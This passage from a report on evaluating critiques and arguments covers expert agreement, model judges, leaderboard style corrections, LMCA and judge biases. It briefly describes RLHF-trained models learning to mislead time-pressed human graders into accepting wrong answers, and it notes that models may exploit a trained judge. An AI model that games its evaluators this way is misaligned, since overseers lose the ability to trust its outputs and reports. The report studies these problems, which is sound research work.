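Agreement also depended on which systems were compared. For the two systems that differed most in quality, the annotators agreed on 73.1% of pairs, and the model judge agreed with them on 83.7%. For the two best systems, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. Adding one obviously bad system to the test could therefore make a judge look much better.

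#### Ranking systems and judging single reports

Overall, the model judge's score matched an annotator's choice on 51.6% of pairs, close to the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. The researchers compared whole rankings using a version of Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. On pairs where the annotators had agreed, it was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for reports.

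Judges are better at ranking systems than at choosing between two individual reports because many of their errors cancel out. Suppose system X writes a better report than system Y on 70 of 100 questions, and a judge picks the better report 65% of the time. X will win about 56 of the 100 comparisons (70 × 0.65 + 30 × 0.35), so the judge correctly puts X ahead despite getting about 35 comparisons wrong. This judge would be much less help to someone deciding which of two particular reports to trust.

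Errors don't cancel if the judge consistently favours one system. The model judge ranked the research assistant Elicit second of the six systems, while the annotators ranked it fifth. When the researchers left Elicit out, tau for the systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where annotators agreed. These higher figures are weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because the researchers removed the system that had lowered agreement the most. They had also converted all the reports to the same format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read.

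#### Separate ratings for each criterion

An annotator may prefer one report for its coverage, its citations or something else, so in a further test the annotators also rated each report on the judge's four measures. They flagged irrelevant passages, scored how well the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This took 90 minutes per question instead of 45 to 50.

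Hwang and colleagues ran two versions of this test. For the near-expert version, the four computer scientists each chose five existing questions in or near their field. For the deep-expert version, all five annotators each wrote five questions on a subject they knew intimately, often from their own research. The table shows how often the model judge's scores agreed with the annotators' overall preferences and with their separate ratings.

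| Model judge's score | Near experts: preference | Near experts: separate rating | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: separate rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

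The judge's recall score matched the near experts' ratings of coverage on 58.3% of pairs, but it matched their overall preference on only 25%. Guessing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would have matched a third. The judge was measuring coverage moderately well, and the near experts were choosing reports largely for other reasons.

Separate ratings did little for citation precision, probably because the annotators and the judge had checked different claims. When 15 other researchers checked the same claims as the judge, they agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim and 69% on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge was more lenient.

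The annotators also weighed the criteria differently. One annotator's medals most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether claims had enough support. This probably explains much of why two careful readers so often chose different winners.

#### Near experts and deep experts

The model's agreement with human experts on the overall score was lower for deep experts (57.3%) than for near experts (65.0%), although a good judge might be expected to agree more with people who know the subject better. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judges reports more like a general researcher than like a specialist. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The near-expert test had only 60 pairs and the deep-expert test had 75, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The two tests also used different questions, and the researchers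 had to replace Elicit with another system in the deep-expert test.

In a follow-up, the annotators reviewed 151 passages where they and the judge disagreed about relevance, and saw the judge's reasons where it had given any. Near experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer in 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise, near experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. The near experts may have learned from the judge's reasons, or they may have been less able to see the flaws in them.

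### Comparing professional work

OpenAI has used expert comparisons for a much wider range of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accountancy and film editing. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and a task took a professional about seven hours. The results include legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Few are critiques, but like critiques, most have no answer key.

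For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and the graders had to explain their choices in writing. They agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The explanations give some information that a choice alone leaves out. For example, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. But the graders could sometimes guess which model had written a text, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

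In the original *GDPval* study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human expert's or better. A later *GDPval* poster put the leading model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages combine wins and ties, which Epoch AI treats as a separate measure from wins alone. A model with 80 wins and 5 ties in 100 comparisons gets the same 85% as one with 40 wins and 45 ties, though the first is clearly better than the professionals and the second may be only somewhat better. Still, comparing each model with a human expert is more informative than only ranking models against each other, because a model could top such a ranking just by beating other bad models.

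The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, with Elo ratings from blind comparisons. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models released in November 2026, the leaders are almost level:

| Model | Elo rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
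| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |

On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51% of the time, so the order of the top three means very little. The ratings are relative to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is set at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time, but its rating doesn't show how often it would beat a professional.

Expert comparisons are expensive, so researchers often try to replace the experts with a model. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with their experts 66% of the time, but they still recommend using people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

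### Arena and its style correction

Anyone can vote on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, partly because the model is easy to extend. The most important extension corrects for style.

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published a ranking that controlled for four features: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The correction adds these features to the formula. If *P* is the probability that a voter prefers model X's answer to model Y's, then

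log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = (rating of X − rating of Y) + *b* × (extra length of X's answer) + similar terms for headers, bold text and lists

where the ratings are the natural logarithms of the strengths. The computer estimates *b* and the ratings together from the votes. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time, which makes the left side about 0.41. If X's answers are longer and the length term accounts for 0.30 of that, X's lead in the ratings is only 0.11. X would then win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

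Arena found that length had a much larger effect than the other three features. The correction changed the order of the leading models. On a set of hard requests, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

The correction assumes that extra length adds nothing of value, or at least that the voters' taste for length is separate from their judgement of the content. When that is false, as it sometimes is, the correction removes part of a real difference in quality, as the length adjustment in FOXGLOVE may have done. Critique C, for example, is longer than a bare denial because it gives a reason. The correction also uses the same *b* for every request, though readers may want a long answer about tax law and a short one about the capital of France. Finally, it adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count, so a model that flatters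 the user or sounds more certain than it should keeps its advantage.

Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, makes a similar correction in its ranking. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, it controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. Controlling for loading time is the easiest to justify, because it has no bearing on what the answer argues.

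Correcting for style doesn't help if developers can choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers privately tested models on Arena and published selected scores, and that companies with closed models got more of the site's data than open-source developers did. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be too high by chance, even if every vote was honest. Access to the data also lets a developer tune a model to the preferences of Arena's voters, which may differ from those of people who need sound arguments.

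### Convincing arguments and sound ones

An argument can persuade its readers without being sound. Critique D, which blames the traffic on lorries passing through, may convince a council that hasn't seen the traffic count. If most members prefer it to Critique C, the Bradley–Terry model will rate it higher, and collecting more votes from people who haven't seen the count will only make that rating more precise.

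Researchers need questions with known answers to show that people fall for convincing but wrong arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) used such questions to test models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. Participants accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The time limit probably made them easier to mislead, and the models are now old. But people who grade critiques are often short of time too, and they have no answer key that could reveal the same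 problem.

The GDPval results hint that presentation influences even experts who spend an hour on a comparison. The experts favored Claude Opus 4.1 most, and it was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out that both models did much better against professionals on formatted files than on plain text. Claude, for instance, won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs. According to The Decoder, neat formatting probably swayed the graders, even when the content was no better.

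That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks also differ from the others in occupation and type, so the models may have been worse at them. Layout is also part of the job when someone asks for a slide deck. A better test would give graders the same content in two formats. The study comes closest to this with a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and its layout. The prompt removed the black squares that had spoiled over half of the model's PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Since the prompt also asked for correct content, formatting may not explain all of the gain.

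#### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Another approach is to ask separately which argument is more logical and which is more persuasive. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* uses an existing collection of 1,271 short arguments from an online debate portal, on 20 topics. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of arguments on the same topic for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, which correspond to cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy.

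The collection has 13,952 compared pairs, about a third of all possible pairs of arguments on the same topic. The researchers gave the same pairs to 12 open models, with three kinds of prompt, and had each model answer "A", "B" or "Tie" three times. They took the majority answer and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into rankings, counting a tie as one win for each argument.

Llama 3.3 70B did best when its prompt included three example comparisons. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 52.9% of pairs, compared with about 47% for always answering "A". The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for the model and calls this moderate agreement, but something is wrong with the kappas, because the paper also reports 0.41 to 0.44 for a judge who always gives the same answer, and that judge's kappa must be 0. The crowdworkers chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie about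 13%. If Llama's answers had a similar split, its kappa would be about 0.22.

The rankings are better evidence that Llama had learned something. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the crowdworkers' scores, compared with 0.10 for always answering "A". Two other models, Olmo 2 7B and Mistral 22B, agreed with the crowdworkers on roughly 40% to 45% of pairs but produced rankings with correlations near zero. They chose the second argument too often, regardless of its content. Because the second argument was often the right answer, this bias produced some agreement without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

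Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with each other far more than with people, with a correlation of 0.83 between their scores. The two models may share preferences that the crowdworkers didn't have, or the crowdworkers' choices may be too noisy for any judge to match closely. Only one person compared each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

The result most relevant to separating convincing arguments from sound ones is that Llama agreed with the crowdworkers about equally often on all three qualities, with 53.0% of pairs for logic, 52.8% for rhetoric and 53.0% for dialectic. It may have judged each quality equally well, or it may have given much the same overall verdict each time. The prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other two qualities, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might mistake confident phrasing for good logic. Testing models on pairs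 in which the more persuasive argument is known to be the weaker one would settle this. Critiques C and D would make such a pair once someone had counted the lorries.

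## Language models as judges

The LMCA raters needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, while a language model can rate one in seconds. To test whether a model rates critiques well, researchers have it rate critiques that experts have already rated and compare the two sets of scores. How good the model looks depends partly on how they compare the scores.

### Scoring a judge against experts

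In 2025, Cooper and colleagues mainly tested whether a model ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert did. For example, if the expert gave three critiques overall scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model gave them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the two would agree on which critique was best but disagree on the order of the other two.

| Pair | Gap between the experts' scores | Model's order | Loss |
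|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.5 | Same | 0 |
| First and third | 0.8 | Same | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.3 | Reversed | 0.3 |

The model reversed one pair, so its loss on this position is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1. If it had given the last two critiques equal scores, only half of that pair's gap would have counted. The *weighted pairwise ranking error* is the average loss over all positions.

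Whether 0.1 is a good result depends on how far apart the experts' scores are. A judge who guessed would have an average error of half the average gap between scores, or about 0.27 in this example. Across LMCA, guessing gave an error of 0.173, so the scores of critiques of the same position typically differed by about 0.35. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison, had an error of 0.080, a little under half the error from guessing.

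A model that scored the three critiques 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would get a perfect result on this measure, although anyone relying on its scores would discard an excellent critique. The measure also can't use positions that have only one critique. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measured how far models' scores were from the experts', with the same formula they used to compare human raters. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's average distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208.

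The 2026 version of the benchmark instead uses the score that Epoch AI reports, which is 100 times the judge's correlation with the experts' average ratings. This score covers every critique, including those that are the only critique of their position. But a judge can raise its correlation by learning that some positions attract better critiques than others, even if it can't tell which of two critiques of the same position is better.

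The estimated ceiling of about 85 comes from the agreement between experts. If *Q* is the variance in the critiques' true quality and *E* the variance of each expert's independent errors, two experts have an expected correlation of *Q* / (*Q* + *E*). A perfect judge makes no errors, so its correlation with an expert's scores is the square root of that:

√(*Q* / (*Q* + *E*))

If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.72, a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of √0.72, or about 0.85, with each expert's. On these assumptions, a model with a correlation of 0.75 would match an expert better than a second expert typically does, but would still be well short of perfect.

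The calculation treats all errors in the ratings as random. But Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques in LMCA, many of them alone, and some of her errors may come from consistent tastes. A model that learned those tastes could score above 85 without being any better at judging arguments.

### How Claude Opus 4 misjudged Aunt Dahlia

Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on LMCA when rating a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The critique was that the first premise, about what Aunt Dahlia believes, already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

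The model's written explanation covers the rubric item by item. It gives the critique the full score for centrality, as the experts did. Under strength, the model correctly writes that the premise describes a belief and that the "ought" is part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. This is enough to defeat the critique, but the model then writes that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the belief, calls this a well-known fallacy and scores the critique's strength at 0.9.

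The other scores followed from this mistake. Opus 4 gave the critique full marks for correctness, while the experts gave it 0.2, 0 and 0. It also called the critique insightful in its closing remarks. Because its scores were consistent with each other, someone who checked only whether the explanation supported the overall score would have found nothing wrong. The critique resembles a sound objection that philosophers often make to arguments of this kind, and the resemblance may have misled the model.

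Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. The "thinking" modes that let models reason at length before answering made little difference in 2025. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers' best guess was that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

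Reasoning before giving a rating may now make language models more accurate judges. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it had to give a rating straight away.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Newer and larger models generally did better in the 2025 comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error of 0.158, only slightly better than guessing, while GPT-4o had 0.146 and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined the correlation score with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other tests 20% each.

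*ACCoRD* tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, researchers might ask a model how likely free buses are to cut traffic, then ask another copy of it how likely they are to cut both traffic and pollution. The second probability can't be higher than the first. Models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and its index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. A model that often breaks the constraints can't be reasoning well about these questions, but a consistent model can still be wrong. A model that answers 100% to both questions about buses satisfies the constraint, even if free buses would cut neither traffic nor pollution.

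*DTBench* has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do, or in which the model interacts with copies of itself. Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%. Another 130 questions about a model's attitudes to such decisions don't count towards the index because they have no objectively correct answers.

The index rescales the results so that guessing scores 0. Its estimated ceiling is 91, since a perfect judge would get about 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the other tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the room for improvement was in LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that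 models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling about a year later. Companies have released stronger models since August, so the top score has probably risen.

The 2025 and 2026 figures can't be combined into one trend because the measure and the dataset both changed. The LMCA part of the index tests models only as judges of critiques. A model that can recognise a good critique may not be able to write one. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a test of writing.

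### Showing a judge rated examples

Testing how well models write critiques requires grading new critiques. Cooper and colleagues use a model judge that is given expert ratings of other critiques of the same position. For example, if LMCA has three rated critiques of a position, one model writes a fourth, and another model rates it using the rubric, the three critiques and their scores. The researchers report that these ratings are fairly accurate.

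The examples probably help because they show how the experts read the position. Differences of interpretation caused most of the large disagreements between LMCA's human raters. If the examples show that experts gave 0.05 to Critique B, which corrects the $4 million figure, and 0.7 to Critique C, which is about parking, the judge can infer that the councillor's case depends on the fare and not on the exact cost. The scores also show how strict the experts are. However, the judge may reward critiques just for resembling highly rated examples. It might give a high score to another critique about parking that misses the point of Critique C, and underrate an original objection because it resembles none of the examples.

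A test with research proposals gives some reason to worry about this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to score them. They then asked models which of two proposals a researcher had preferred, using only the 92 pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index, did not clearly beat guessing.

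Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the rubric made some models more accurate, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. The examples came from other research questions, so they couldn't show a judge how experts had interpreted the problem at hand. Examples on the same position, as in LMCA, may therefore be more useful.

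The TASTE results are uncertain. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, and the pairs overlap because they draw on only 50 proposals. Still, the gap between the models and the researchers is large enough to suggest that a model can be good at rating critiques without being good at judging which research is worth doing.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

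A developer can also train a judge on expert ratings instead of putting a few of them in its prompt. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to do this with the open model Qwen 3.6-27B.

The usual way to get a rating is to have a model reason in writing several times and average its scores. This is slow, and training a model to do it is hard because experts would have to write explanations as well as scores. The researchers asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to each digit before producing one, and the researchers averaged the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 5 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 1 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 6.9. This method always gives the same critique the same rating. Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher than with written reasoning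 (0.108 against 0.100).

The researchers trained Qwen to spread its probability across the digits in a bell curve centred on the expert's score. Nearby digits get some probability too, which makes sense when the expert might easily have chosen one of them. If training had rewarded only the right average, the model could have produced an average of 5 by giving 1 and 9 equal probability. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged.

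They divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways, and training reduced the error on the test critiques every time. On average it closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. A follow-up on one of the five divisions suggests that they had stopped too early:

| Passes through the training critiques | Error in English | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
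| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer training halved the error using only 262 critiques. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught Qwen philosophy, and the researchers conclude that the model already had abilities that ordinary prompting did not bring out.

#### Did the judge learn about arguments or about authors?

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques, which in LMCA are mainly model-written. Before training, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the weak model-written critiques in one test set and 10% of the weak human-written ones. Its average scores for the two groups, 0.72 and 0.62, were both far too high. After training, it gave none of these critiques 0.9 or more.

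Part of the difference between 29% and 10% may arise because the LMCA team used model judges to select many of the model-written critiques. The researchers think this effect was fairly weak, because nobody selected the critiques to fool Qwen specifically. The percentages also represent only about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human ones.

The improvement is also hard to interpret, because a judge could lower its error on LMCA by learning to mark down anything that sounds like a model. The researchers checked for this by testing Qwen on rewritten critiques, and the trained version kept its advantage. In Mandarin, the trained version did worse than the original Qwen on two of the five test sets, though the longer training seems to fix this.

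These tests show that Qwen hadn't simply memorised phrases from the training critiques, but it may still have relied on cues that survive rewriting. For example, if models tend to raise several minor objections where people develop one, a rewritten critique would still have that pattern. A stricter test would measure the ranking error on pairs in which a model wrote both critiques, so that recognising the author wouldn't help.

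The researchers see the judge as a step towards training models to write better critiques, and they expect that models would find ways to exploit it.

### Judges that agree with one another

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement between two model judges can be misleading. People sometimes check a model judge by asking a second model, and trust the verdict more if both prefer the same text.

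In one study, 105 people who had written AI papers compared pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. People had written some of the drafts, and nine AI systems had written the rest. For each pair, the experts decided which draft had better coverage of the literature, support for its claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. They could call a tie or say that both drafts were bad. The experts clearly preferred the human drafts. When they compared a human draft with a system's and picked a winner for overall usefulness, they chose the system's draft 208 of 904 times (23%).

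Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B with a minimal prompt. The table shows how the experts and the model ranked the drafts for overall usefulness.

| Author of the drafts | Experts' rank | Model judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
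| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the judge and the experts for overall usefulness, and between 0.43 and 0.55 for the other qualities. They conclude that model judges disagree badly with experts. The rankings in the table suggest a narrower problem. They give a correlation of about 0.64 for overall usefulness, which perhaps differs from the reported figure because that figure comes from a different set of comparisons. Without the human drafts, the correlation rises to 0.97, so the judge was very good at ranking AI systems but very bad at comparing them with people. A company that used it to decide whether to replace human reviewers would be seriously misled, though it might never notice a problem when choosing between two of its own models.

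Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on 75% of comparisons of overall usefulness, but Qwen agreed with the experts on only 61%. The agreement between the models therefore did not reveal how often Qwen differed from the experts. If DeepSeek also matched the experts 61% of the time and the two models made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 52% of comparisons (0.61 × 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.39). The observed 75% suggests that they often made the same mistakes.

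Agreement between judges is good evidence only when they would be unlikely to share an error, and models that have learned from similar text can easily share one. In an extreme case, two judges that always choose the longer critique will agree every time. If the longer critique is better in 60 of 100 pairs, both judges are right only 60 times, and adding a third judge that does the same doesn't change the verdicts.

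The experts agreed with one another on 86% of the comparisons of overall usefulness, so the lack of a clear answer can't explain why the models disagreed with them there. Disagreement with the experts on research suggestions and the support for claims is weaker evidence that the models judge poorly. Two experts agreed only 56% of the time on each of these, less often than the two models agreed with each other, and no judge could have closely matched experts who were so divided.

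#### Calibrating the judge

Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by adding expert-rated comparisons to its prompt. They chose examples that resembled the new drafts in topic or structure, and added research suggestions from expert-written drafts. The correlation rose from 0.467 to 0.792 for overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 for research suggestions, but only from 0.552 to 0.576 for coverage. Examples chosen at random helped less.

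Most of this gain might come from ranking the human drafts higher. If the judge had moved them from eighth place to third and changed nothing else, the correlation between the rankings in the table would have risen from 0.64 to 0.94. The added suggestions came from human drafts, so the judge may have learned from them to recognise the sort of thing people propose. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the judge had become much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge calibrated this way could favour fashionable topics and discourage unconventional work.

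### Unstable overall verdicts

Models don't always agree with one another. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six models rank the arguments in 300 debates written by other models. Some debates were collections of 40 separate arguments, and others were exchanges of 20. The average Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings was 0.34 for the collections and 0.31 for the exchanges, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In one debate about police searches, the judges placed the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th.

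Misra and colleagues suspected that ranking a whole debate at once combines too many judgements. They instead asked each model how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and combined the answers with a formula:

score = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

The attack on an argument is the sum of its attackers' scores, each multiplied by the strength of the attack. The argument's defence is a similar sum over the arguments that attack its attackers. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer recalculates them until they stop changing.

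Suppose Critique C is the only attack on the councillor's case for free buses, and someone attacks C in turn by pointing out that many commuters park free at work. Both attacks have full strength, 1.

- Nobody attacks the reply about free parking, so its score is 1.
- The reply attacks C and nobody defends it, so C scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.
- C attacks the councillor's case and the reply defends it, so the case scores (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07.

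When Misra and colleagues ranked the arguments by these scores, the average tau between judges rose to about 0.62 in both kinds of debate. Five of the six judges now put the argument about police searches first, and the sixth put it second. When the researchers only explained to the judges what kind of strength they meant, tau rose slightly for the collections, to 0.39, but fell to 0.06 for the exchanges.

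More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better rankings. In the bus example, the reply about free parking scores 1 whether or not anyone parks free at work, because the formula doesn't include whether a claim is true. The councillor's case scores higher than that reply only because someone attacked the case and someone else defended it, while nobody attacked the reply. It isn't obvious that an argument should score higher for surviving one objection than for facing none.

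Misra and colleagues report that GRASP scores did not track how convincing people found the arguments. They take this as a sign that GRASP measures how well an argument stands up to the attacks in the debate, rather than how persuasive it is. That is possible, but scores that measured nothing important would also fail to match people's judgements. They acknowledge that they have little evidence from people on whether the scores capture what they intend. The method also requires many judgements, with 1,560 needed for 40 arguments.

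This method lets a reader inspect the steps behind a ranking. If the ranking looks wrong, the reader can use the table of attacks to find the judgement that produced it, which isn't possible with only a ranking of 40 arguments.

### Essays, debate speeches and social science

Model judges agree with people more on some kinds of text than on others. Agreement can be high for student essays, as it was in *iRULER* when the judge had a structured rubric. Student essays differ widely in quality and their common faults are familiar, so judging them is easier than deciding which of two competent objections weakens an argument more.

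*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by 23 models with human ratings of 631 opening debate speeches. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. Human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as the human raters did, but it gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

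A judge like this would do well on correlation but badly on absolute agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the 70B model but was worse at ranking the speeches. The 8B model's scores were distributed more like people's, which can raise kappa even if the judge often puts speeches in the wrong order.

The strongest judges also rated speeches written by GPT-4.1 above those of the human debaters. Given the findings of LitReview Arena, this preference for model-written text is hard to trust. The judges in this study are also old now, and newer ones might rate the speeches differently.

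*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) sets out a plan for a broader comparison. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reports, had evaluations of 59 papers. GPT-5 Pro was to review the same papers, score them on the same criteria and give an uncertainty estimate for each score.

Two parts of the design deal with problems that affect most tests of model judges. The published evaluations might be in the model's training data, so a later phase will use papers whose human evaluations have not yet appeared. The evaluators also predict how prestigious a journal will publish each paper. Researchers can eventually check these predictions against where the papers were published, which lets them compare people and models by an independent standard. But publication in a leading journal is only a rough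 sign of quality.

### Which biases are established?

Some biases are much better established than others in current models that judge argumentative text. Researchers often list the biases together as if the evidence for each were equally good, but much of that evidence comes from old models or from tasks such as answering factual questions.

The clearest evidence concerns the order in which texts are presented. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two research proposals in a pair, the probabilities that models gave each one changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed their answers most also tended to be the least accurate. Averaging a model's answers over both orders, as the researchers did, removes any advantage of position, but it doesn't make an inconsistent model a better judge. Models that rate one text at a time, as in LMCA, avoid order effects.

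Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told them not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each answered it in 42% of cases. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A judge with this habit might prefer a critique that follows the instructions neatly to one that finds the real flaw.

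The evidence that judges prefer text by models is strong but harder to interpret. The low rank of the human drafts in LitReview Arena is a very large effect, and Zhao and colleagues found that uncalibrated GPT, Claude and Llama judges also disagreed with the experts. But the human drafts differed from the others in content as well as style, and no test changed the style alone. Having a model rewrite the human drafts without altering their claims would show how much the style matters. Judges don't favour everything a machine writes, since they were especially harsh on the debate speeches by the weakest automatic systems.

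A judge might also rate its own writing, or that of closely related models, above that of other models. LitReview Arena shows only a hint of this. When the human drafts are left out, the Qwen judge ranked each of the two Qwen systems one place higher than the experts did, which could easily be chance.

There is some evidence that older models favour famous authors. Reinstein and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues changed the names and institutions on economics papers. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured papers attributed to elite universities and prominent men. Hiding the author's name removes this cue, and LMCA's judges see only the position and the critique.

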